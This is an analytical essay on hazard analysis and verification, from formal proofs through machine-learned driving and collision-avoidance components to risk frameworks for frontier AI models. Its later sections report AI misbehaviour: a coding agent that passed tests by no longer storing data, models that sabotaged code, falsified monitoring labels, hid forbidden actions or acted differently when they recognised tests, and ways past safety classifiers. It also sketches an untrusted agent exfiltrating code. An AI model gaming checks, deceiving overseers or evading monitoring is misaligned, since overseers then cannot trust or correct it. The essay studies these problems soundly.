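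In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2016) says that Jackson's analysis showed the hazard analysis in Leveson's example to be incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's ontological hazard analysis to the same example and found features that Jackson's analysis had missed. Ladkin was recalling the exchange more than five years later and does not say what the features were, so his account is weak evidence that his method is better than Jackson's. It is stronger evidence that a clean formal analysis can be incomplete. Jackson's model has a further gap if the enclosure is large enough to walk into. Someone could step inside and close the door, and the model would then treat the source as covered and out of everyone's reach, even though the person inside could touch it.

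Jackson's group also found mistakes in systems that people had built. The US National Security Agency had commissioned Tokeneer as an example of how to develop secure software, and the company Praxis built it with a formal specification of about 120 pages and code in SPARK. Jackson reports one error in the stated security property itself and another in the specification for unlocking the door, which omitted a timer check for the case where the user withdrew the token after the time limit. In a proton therapy centre, the software was meant to block the beam when someone opened the treatment room door, but a failure in event logging would abort that action. The programmers had in effect added a guard, "logging works", to a safety action that should not have depended on it. The room also had a separate hardware safety system.

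Ladkin brought up the 2010 exchange in an argument about whether hazard analysis can ever be complete. He advised showing completeness relative to an objective criterion and then looking for phenomena the criterion does not cover. Rae objected, in a passage Ladkin quotes, that this works only if analysts can build a complete causal model of the system and keep it accurate. Ladkin replied that, as far as he knew, his critics had never carried out an ontological hazard analysis, which may be true but does not answer the objection.

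Rae also argued, in a later exchange with Ladkin, that strengthening a model's internal validity weakens its external validity, meaning how well it fits the world. In the first Tokeneer door, for example, the rule that people approach only a closed door simplified the proof but misrepresented how people behave. Modellers may be tempted to make such simplifications, but the loss of external validity is not inevitable, since the SHARCS developers noticed the problem by running their model and then corrected it. Martyn Thomas (2016), who is not the Thomas of the context tables, said in the same discussion that when engineers find something they cannot formalise, it is a useful warning that their knowledge is incomplete.

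### What AI-written proofs change

Working in small steps, with a proof at each one, used to take a great deal of expert time. Stuphorn and colleagues mention another application of ontological hazard analysis, to the security of software downloads for cars, that took 18 person-months. AI has since greatly reduced the expert time needed for the proofs themselves. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) gave whole lemmas to a general coding agent, which proved every one they targeted without expert help. On one project it proved all 318 lemmas, while earlier provers based on language models had proved barely one in eight.

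Larger results followed within months. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. No person could read them all, but nobody needs to, because a program can check every step.

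This removes some of the old reasons for leaving things unproved. The proof in the dispatching study depended on the compiler being correct, but a proof about compiled code does not, for the properties it covers. It is also now practical for engineers to prove progress and deadlines separately, where they might once have run a few scenarios.

Faster proving may help most when a design changes. As *ProofCoder* (2026) points out, a change to a program or its specification can invalidate existing proofs, which then need repair. If each repair takes an hour, engineers can repeat the whole chain after every change, but if it takes weeks, they will be tempted to leave the model as it was while the design changes. Boeing's failure to keep its MCAS assessments up to date was partly a failure of communication, which faster proving would not fix. But when a proof fails after a change, engineers can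 at least see that an old conclusion no longer follows.

Writing a formal model is useful even before anyone finishes a proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an engineer at Anthropic had an AI model formalise some of the company's software. This led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order in which things happen). Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome this but say it does not yet establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck is now the specification, the formal model and the choice of assumptions.

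Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a formal proof that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. The proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, which no amount of testing could do. But a program that left the data unchanged would have the same property, and it would compress nothing. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The modified database passed all the tests, and it would also have passed formal verification if the list of properties to prove had the same gap as the tests.

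Relying on a formal proof also means trusting the proof checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof language Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a false proof. The post recommends some tests for AI-generated Lean code before anyone relies on it. A bug in the checker is a much smaller problem than a poor specification, because one repair to the checker benefits every proof.

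Assumptions deserve more attention than the proof steps. An AI that has to complete a difficult proof has the same three options as Jackson, and adding an assumption will often be the easiest. Reviewers should read the list of assumptions first, and for a level crossing at least one reviewer should know how crushed leaves affect rails. AI can also help by suggesting objects that the vocabulary lacks, and may well suggest the cyclist. Even if cyclists are added and a proof checker confirms the new proof, the checker cannot show that no other objects are missing.

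## Trained components inside a designed system

In the train dispatching study, a chain of proofs ran from six postulates down to program code, and at each level somebody had written down what every part had to do. Such a chain ends early when it reaches a *learned component*, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of a written design. Engineers can still specify what a neural network receives and what it must produce. But the network consists of numbers, often millions of them, which a training program has adjusted until the outputs fit a collection of examples, and nobody has written down which of those numbers stop a car from hitting a child.

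### Where the written design stops

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, gave an early account of this problem for cars. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify each software component completely and can check every refinement against its specification, so that an assessor can trace the code back to a hazard. Developers of a learned component use a training set instead of a complete specification, and any training set leaves out most of the situations the component will encounter. Training also doesn't verify the component, because it only fits the model to the examples.

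According to Salay and colleagues, "identify pedestrians" is an acceptable requirement that engineers can trace to a hazard. Engineers can also specify what the training images must contain, but they cannot write the step in between, a definition of a pedestrian that a programmer could implement. Such a definition may not exist, since people seem to learn categories like this partly from examples. Engineers can add partial rules, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall, but these remove only some of the errors.

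If that is right, insisting on a complete specification would rule out pedestrian detection. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that the standard relax this requirement for such functions and require fault tolerance instead. For example, a system could use two recognisers trained on different data, so that a disagreement between them would expose a failure. This has the same weakness as the two-channel failure budget. If neither recogniser can detect a person in dark clothing, their outputs will match and the failure will go unnoticed.

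They also reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that about 40% of them, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, did not apply to learned components. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted the software part of the standard one requirement at a time and proposed new requirements to fill gaps.

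The standard also leaves out some hazards because it covers only those caused by malfunctions. For instance, a driver may stop watching the road because the automation seems smarter than it is. Salay and colleagues wanted to widen the definition of "hazard" to include this.

### The standards in 2026

Car makers now have ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, which covers risks from "output insufficiencies" (outputs that are not good enough) as well as from systematic errors and random hardware faults. In its summary of the draft, ISO lists the derivation of safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures against failures, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument. It does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which has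 less standing than a full international standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

Aviation has no finished equivalent. A joint committee that SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE set up in 2019 is writing a document named both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025, but in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. According to EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, it was still a draft in late October 2026 and was due on 31 December, with a supporting paper on reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027. Its title has become more modest, changing from a "process standard" for "certification approval" in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) to "development and assurance considerations".

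In response to the EU's AI Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build them into the regulations for particular areas of aviation. At a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) was still presenting the first proposal, along with a "Proposed Issue 03" of its guidance. Under that guidance, developers define the conditions in which the component may operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and measure how well the trained model performs on new data. In the US, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a government report from June, describes uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence.

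All these documents use evidence about data, training and tests in place of the missing lower levels of the design. How well this evidence substitutes for them depends on details that are easier to see in a worked case.

### How AMLAS turns a hazard into a test

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. The method has six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Hawkins and Habli also apply their earlier principle about maintaining intent, so reviewers have to check the model's requirements against the intent of the system's requirements.

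The running example is a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian crossing. In shortened form, its requirements develop like this:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement on the component | At 50 metres from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct position |
| Performance requirement | Identify any person in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and place features within 5 pixels |
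| Robustness requirement | Do this in the defined range of lighting, whatever the person's pose |
| Data requirement | Collect images at all times of day, in sun, cloud, headlights and street lighting |
| Verification | Test on data that played no part in the model's development |

"Detect pedestrians in time" becomes a statistical target between the first row and the second. The first requirement allows no missed pedestrians, while the second allows the component to be wrong in 7 cases out of 100. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge the change. They call the difference between what people intend and what they can write down a "semantic gap", and they doubt that anyone could write a complete set of requirements for a component that works in the open world. They also point out that developers can generally measure a model's performance but not its risk. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more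 dangerous than misreading it as 30, but both count as one error in an accuracy figure.

Whether 0.93 is good enough depends on matters outside the network, such as how often pedestrians step out, how often a driver reacts anyway, and how many deaths society will accept. Under AMLAS, the system's safety engineers handle these matters, and the component's safety case is based on the explicit assumption that they have allocated the right requirements to the component.

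The data requirements contain much of what would otherwise be in a written design. AMLAS groups them under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. To illustrate poor balance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure that was trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male. On accuracy, they cite a medical study in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. The specialists had in effect corrected the model's specification without changing its design.

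### SMIRK's numbers

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When the radar indicates a collision within four seconds, one network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", rejects images unlike the training data. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can. The conditions are deliberately easy: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

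Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something else. The top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The requirement one level down is also absolute, since the component must identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios". The requirements after that use percentages. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from the AMLAS example, rather than calculating it from an acceptable risk of death, and confirmed by testing that it worked for SMIRK.

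An independent team then tested the networks on 208,884 images, which showed human figures that the developers had not used in training:

| Measure | Target | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
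| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first measure cannot reach 100% because almost 4% of the images contain no pedestrian. The detector alone was therefore close to perfect on that measure, but it produced too many false detections. The safety cage solved this but also rejected real people, and the misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927. Like the backup in the AIR6110 wheel brake, the cage added a new cause of a hazard already on the list.

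The last target was looser in the test than in the requirement. As written, the requirement allows at most 1% of five-image runs to fail, where a run fails if the component misses a pedestrian in more than one image. The test allowed 3%. The complete system failed 2.3% of runs, so it passed the test but violated the requirement. Borg and colleagues nevertheless report that all requirements were met. A reviewer could have caught this by comparing the wording of the requirement and the test, as with the Mars Polar Lander.

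The system also misses some people more often than others, which the averages hide. The test images show three people in almost equal numbers: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The safety cage caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were images of the construction worker. The published counts imply that the complete system missed him in more than 8% of the images within that distance, so for him alone it exceeded the 7% limit. The training images had shown only adults in casual and business clothes, which may be why he looked unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues singled out children as the most troublesome group and showed that the system met its targets for them.

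A miss rate also doesn't measure how the misses are spread over time. The camera supplies ten images a second. If a detector misses 7% of images at random, the chance that it misses a person for a whole second is 0.07¹⁰, or about three in a trillion. If it misses the same 7% of people in every image, the system never brakes for them. The target for five-image runs limits this clustering, but a detector that missed the same 3 people in 100 every time could still pass. SMIRK's safety cage makes clustering more likely, because once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it. This is reasonable when the object is a traffic cone, but dangerous when the cage has mistakenly rejected a construction worker.

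The percentages also don't measure whether the car can stop in time. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit two of them. One started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and barely slowed before the impact. Both encounters satisfy the top requirement because it covers only braking, not avoiding a collision.

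Some of the errors counted in the statistics are harmless. If the detector finds a distant child but draws the box inaccurately, the test counts a false detection, although braking would be correct. Borg and colleagues explain this, and they published the data, counts and code that make all these checks possible. They also published a trace matrix, which links the requirements on the component to requirements on the data. It has no links to parts of the detector, which has 191 layers and about 7.5 million adjustable numbers.

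### Looking for hazards inside the model

Another approach extends hazard analysis into the network itself. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes HILLS, a method that applies the guide words of HAZOP at three levels. Its example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock.

| Level | Deviation | Consequence | Possible cause |
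|---|---|---|---|
| System | No data from the camera to the classifier | Erratic path | The sensor stops sending |
| Development of the model | Wrong label | Low accuracy | A person labels an image wrongly |
| Inside the model | Wrong extraction of features | Lost image information | An unsuitable setting in a layer that condenses the image |

Each level has terms that the others lack. At the system level, analysts can name misclassification as a cause of a crash, but they have no terms for the people who labelled the images or for an attacker who contaminated the training data. Those terms appear at the development level, where Qi and colleagues add guide words such as "perturbed" for deliberate interference. Analysts can describe a badly chosen layer, or a learning rate so high that some units stop responding, only at the innermost level.

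The connections between the levels are much weaker than in Ladkin's method, which uses exact definitions. HILLS suggests matching guide words, so that "no action" at one level may be connected with "no localisation" at another. Qi and colleagues concede that this works only in the ideal case where experts happen to choose the same words. They also sketch a network of conditional probabilities, but its numbers are illustrative, and they describe using it in practice as an open challenge.

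The innermost level also has little to do with docking. Advice such as using more layers when the features are imprecise would suit almost any image classifier. The analysis names layers but does not identify which of them recognise the dock, so nobody can trace "find the dock" to a part of the network. The development level seems the most useful of the three, because a team can look for and correct mislabelled images and contaminated data.

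### ACAS Xu, one network at a time

Aircraft collision avoidance is a fairer test of what proof can do for a learned component, because aircraft positions are easier to define than pedestrians. ACAS Xu is a system for unmanned aircraft from the family meant to succeed TCAS II. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. The system chooses among the networks based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height.

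In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Each network has 300 units, and each unit outputs the greater of zero and its input. If the set of units that output zero is fixed, the whole network is a linear function. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, too many to list, so the program considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to.

One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It held for all 42 networks tested. Seven of the ten properties held wherever the program finished, although for one of them it ran out of time on four networks. The program did not finish on an eighth property at all, and the other two properties failed. One failure was a real discrepancy from the table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The other affected 35 networks,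 but people later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so they changed the requirement and kept the networks.

The original checks took between seconds and days. They are now a routine benchmark, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

These properties are component requirements, and each concerns a single piece of advice. Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on a long series of advice, and the aircraft move between one piece and the next. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether the aircraft stay apart to future work.

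### ACAS Xu with the loop closed

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together. They generously assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined the unsafe state as a near mid-air collision, in which the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

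They worked backwards from it:

1. Divide the unsafe states into small regions by position, speed, heading and previous advice. The first attempt had 1,267,200 regions.
2. For each region, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on each grid point, and keep the points where the network gives the advice that leads to the unsafe region.
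4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, in which case the region is unreachable, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the encounter has not yet begun.

The rounding makes the analysed system slightly different from the original. But when Bak and Tran took the collisions they found and replayed them on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came too close. They usually found the first examples in less than a minute.

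In one case, a faster intruder comes from behind, and the system's own aircraft is already moving out of its way when the system orders a turn back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice switches from weak left to strong right seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers represent the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause. If they are right, some of the meaning was lost in how the designers encoded the angle, before the network processed it.

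Random simulation would have exposed some of the danger. In level flight, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 near collisions on average. But in 150 million encounters, no near collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than about 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at about 882 feet per second.

The two studies are consistent. Katz and colleagues proved that particular networks never give particular advice over stated ranges of inputs. Bak and Tran proved by example that aircraft following these networks can nearly collide even in ideal conditions. Nobody had shown that the individual properties were a sufficient set of requirements, and they were not. Bak and Tran studied an early prototype, and their results don't show whether the original table would have done better in the same encounters.

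Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounded inputs never reaches an unsafe state if the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers positions only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran say the method can be extended to continuous time.

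Rounding the inputs also helps because the network then behaves like a large table, which engineers know how to check. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) goes further and restores part of the table itself. A checking module tests whether the current situation falls within a set of stored regions. If it does, the system uses the table's answer, and otherwise it uses the network's. The paper presents a safety argument for this design, aimed at the learning objectives in the aviation committee's unfinished standard. Anything the designers have proved about the table can then carry over, but so can the table's mistakes, since an answer that agrees with the table may still lead to a collision.

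### Driving systems without internal interfaces

SMIRK's networks sit inside a designed structure. The detector identifies pedestrians, other parts check its output, and a separate part brakes. In a larger modular driving system, one part typically produces a list of objects with their positions and speeds, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans a path. Engineers can set a requirement at each boundary between parts, such as a maximum miss rate for pedestrians.

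An *end-to-end* system learns to go directly from sensor data to steering and braking. Salay and colleagues discuss a 2016 example, a network that researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA trained to steer from camera images, and think the software unit "no longer exists" in such a system. Researchers may find regions of the network that seem to detect lanes, but training produced these regions, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end designs.

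Without an object list, a requirement to miss at most 7% of pedestrians cannot be applied. Requirements on the whole car, such as not hitting people, still apply. Testing these directly avoids translating them into requirements on pedestrian detection, a step that caused much trouble in SMIRK. For example, if the car stops for a child, it no longer matters that the box around the child was badly drawn.

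The disadvantage of an end-to-end network is the amount of test evidence it needs. After *n* independent encounters without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million representative encounters, all without a failure. In a modular system, developers who retrain the detector can keep their evidence about the planner, as long as the new detector still meets the planner's assumptions. Retraining an end-to-end network may change any part of its behaviour, so it is hard to tell which of the three million results still apply. Salay and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that end-to-end training needs exponentially more data in some cases. The result comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who lead Mobileye, a company that sells modular systems, but this commercial interest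 does not invalidate the mathematics.

Developers of end-to-end systems have a good argument against fixed interfaces between components. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in October 2025 that the boundary between perception and planning is ill-defined, and that a network trained as a whole can use information that a fixed interface would discard. An object list, like the vocabulary of a hazard analysis, can describe only what it has terms for. If the list has no entry for a loose panel in the road, the planner cannot avoid one, however clearly it appears in the camera image. An end-to-end network might have learned to steer around the panel, but nobody can infer from the design that it has.

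Tesla also says that its network can produce readable intermediate results, such as a map of the occupied space around the car. These help engineers investigate a failure, but they are weaker than an interface because the steering does not have to depend on them. The map could show a pedestrian correctly while the part of the network that steers failed to use the same evidence. In a modular system, the planner receives little besides the object list, so it needs a correct list to produce a correct plan.

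Some companies now combine the two designs. In December 2025, Waymo described how it trains its driving model as a whole but keeps explicit representations of objects and roads, and checks the planned path separately. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that its system for a new Mercedes-Benz runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventionally engineered safety system. This resembles the envelope of known safe behaviour that Salay and colleagues suggested in 2017. The separate check again gives engineers a written part to which they can attach a safety constraint. The checker must detect a pedestrian before it can veto a path that would hit one, so it needs its own target for missed pedestrians. Engineers must also show that it does not miss the same people as the network.

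## General-purpose models, which have no designed parts

An end-to-end driving network has only one job, but a general-purpose language model writes code, answers medical questions and runs experiments. Its developer cannot list all its tasks in advance or write a requirement for each. Developers of the most capable models therefore start with the harms they fear and work down, much as an STPA team does. They arrive at behavioral tendencies produced by training, whereas an STPA team would arrive at a component such as a barrier or a timer.

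### From mass deaths to a refusal

Suppose the loss is that a model helps someone kill many people. The table uses biological weapons as the example and combines steps described by Anthropic, OpenAI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Example | What must be true for coverage to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Biological weapons | Every way the model could contribute to mass deaths belongs to a listed domain |
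| Threat scenario | People without training get help with steps they could not manage alone | Every dangerous route within the domain matches a scenario |
| Capability threshold | The model can give such people substantial help | No scenario can succeed with a model below the threshold |
| Evaluation | Test questions and tasks | A model above the threshold will show it in the tests |
| Safeguard | A classifier that blocks dangerous answers | It works for every wording and every way of reaching the model |
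| Written behaviour policy | "Refuse serious help with such weapons" | The policy covers whatever the safeguard misses, and people agree on its meaning |
| Training | Examples and scores based on the policy | The scores reward what the policy's writers meant |
| Trained behaviour | The model refuses | It behaves the same way in use as in training and tests |

Two of these levels, the classifier and the model's own refusal, do the same job in parallel, like the two channels in a failure budget, rather than one refining the other. So it matters whether they fail on the same requests.

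The safety chapter of the EU's July 2025 code lists four domains that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks and write scenarios for each one they identify. At the level crossing, the geometry was almost enough to show that the list of hazards was complete. A list of domains has no similar support, because a domain is a subject and a hazard is a state of the system. A hazard in Leveson and Thomas's sense might be "a person who wants to cause mass deaths has received help from the model that they could not easily get elsewhere". This covers every kind of weapon but omits deaths that nobody intended. A model that gave millions of people slightly wrong advice about a common medicine could kill many of them without this hazard occurring.

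Scenarios narrow the domain further, usually by specifying who is seeking help. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set separate thresholds for helping people with a basic technical education and for helping state programmes. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". A scenario about untrained people would not have covered them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is unusually explicit about the assumption behind such scenarios. Its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not want, rests on eight numbered claims, and the seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient". This is close to claiming that the list of hazards is complete, and a reviewer can challenge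 it directly because it has its own number and section.

A threshold then replaces a scenario with a property of the model. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence in August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, might qualify. Two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further evaluations had convinced the company that it did. Because the definition assumes the right tools, a tester who gives the model fewer tools than its users will have may place it below the threshold. If the developer adds a tool later, the old result no longer establishes whether the model meets the threshold, even though the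 model is the same.

Thresholds also change. Anthropic brought three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July, and its risk report lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report (Anthropic, 2026). An old finding of "below the threshold" may therefore refer to a threshold that has since changed, just as "maximum authority" came to mean a larger movement on the 737 MAX.

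A safeguard can have a gap even when everything above the safeguard level is sound. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months on the route that contractors used to reach its models. Biological weapons were on the list of risks and the classifiers existed, but nobody had made sure that every route went through them. This was an ordinary engineering failure, and a trace link from the risk to the classifier would have looked correct throughout. A diagram of every route to the model, with the classifier marked on each, might have exposed the gap.

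It is harder to establish that a classifier works for every wording, because nobody can list the wordings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a substitute. The company set out to build an internal method of finding ways past its classifiers that would do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for them in return for rewards. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of reward programmes that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. Ladkin and Sieker would call this completeness relative to a criterion, and the criterion here is what the outsiders found. As with Stuphorn's 95%, a weakness that both the system and the outsiders missed does not affect the comparison.

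Developers respond by adding layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse once the public can use it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. The layers are worth having, but a classifier and a model may have learned from much the same text, so it is hard to assume that they fail independently.

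### Intended, written and actual objectives

In 2018 Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three specifications of an AI system. Analytics India Magazine summarises them as the "wishes", the "blueprint" and the "behaviour": what people want, what they use to build the system, and what the system does. At Warsaw, the wishes and the blueprint didn't match, because a condition on shock absorbers stood in for "on the ground". When the behaviour of ordinary software departs from the blueprint, somebody can find and correct the mistake in the code, but when a trained model departs from a policy, there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

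In 2018 the blueprint was typically a formula, such as the score in a game. Developers now also write long policies in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They then turn the policy into examples and scores for training, often with another model as the judge. This adds a step that the 2018 scheme did not separate out. Even when a policy describes exactly what its writers want, the scores can reward something slightly different.

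*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own policies, using each developer's own models as judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Models can be poor judges, but a gap at least shows an inconsistency between how a developer's models behave and how they apply its policies as judges.

Some of the problems come from the policies themselves. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote scenarios in which two legitimate values conflict and gave them to twelve models. In over 70,000 cases the models responded very differently from one another, and the researchers traced many of these disagreements to principles that contradict each other or allow more than one reading. Training cannot make a model follow a policy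 in cases where it requires two incompatible things. In Thomas's context tables, the same problem would appear as a row in which both acting and not acting are hazardous.

Training on a written rule can have a large effect. In 2025 OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained the model o3 to reason about a short set of rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking restrictions or withholding information. Across 26 tests, the share of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced covert action. The improvement in ordinary use is therefore probably smaller than in the tests, though nobody knows by how much.

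The 2026 evidence consists mainly of cases. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presents four from that summer, in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions AI systems hacking real targets and trying to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Cases like these establish that models can depart from written policies after training, but not how often they do.

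Training may also hide an ability instead of removing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. With most of the training methods they tested, the knowledge still appeared to be there, behind something like a hidden switch. A test would wrongly show that such a model lacks the knowledge, and the threshold level based on that test would also be wrong.

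### One try and many tries

Most evaluations give an average over single attempts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show in *Humanity's First Exam* that this average is a poor measure of consistency. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into families of four close variants. For 18 models, they compared the score on a single try with the share of families in which the model answered every variant correctly on every try.

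| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once within a family | 100% |
| Right every time within a family | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

With four variants and four tries at each, a perfect score on a family requires 16 right answers. If a model got each answer right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a perfect score on 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of families. The models got perfect scores on more families than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. A tester therefore learns little by repeating a question the model has already answered correctly, and a single failure is a good reason to try similar questions.

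These questions are harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models got wrong. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and none of the questions test whether a model refuses a dangerous request. A model can score 97% and still fail on some variant in one family out of seven, which matters for any evaluation that reports one try per question.

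The gap affects two levels of the developer's chain in opposite ways. A capability threshold concerns the best result that a persistent user could obtain, so a single-try score is too low. A refusal has to hold every time, so a single-try score is too generous. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can choose the wording and try again, and against a model that refuses 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

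1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Clustering changes this figure but doesn't reliably help either side. Most wordings may fail every time, but one that works once will probably work again, and the person who found it can pass it on.

### STPA applied to an AI research agent

The developers' chain resembles a hazard analysis, but Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observes that their published frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting without describing a structured way to identify hazards. He applied STPA to a case from *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Korbak and colleagues. In that case, an AI company uses a language-model agent of unknown trustworthiness to help with its research. The agent can read and write the company's code and browse the web, and the danger is that it sends secret code outside the company.

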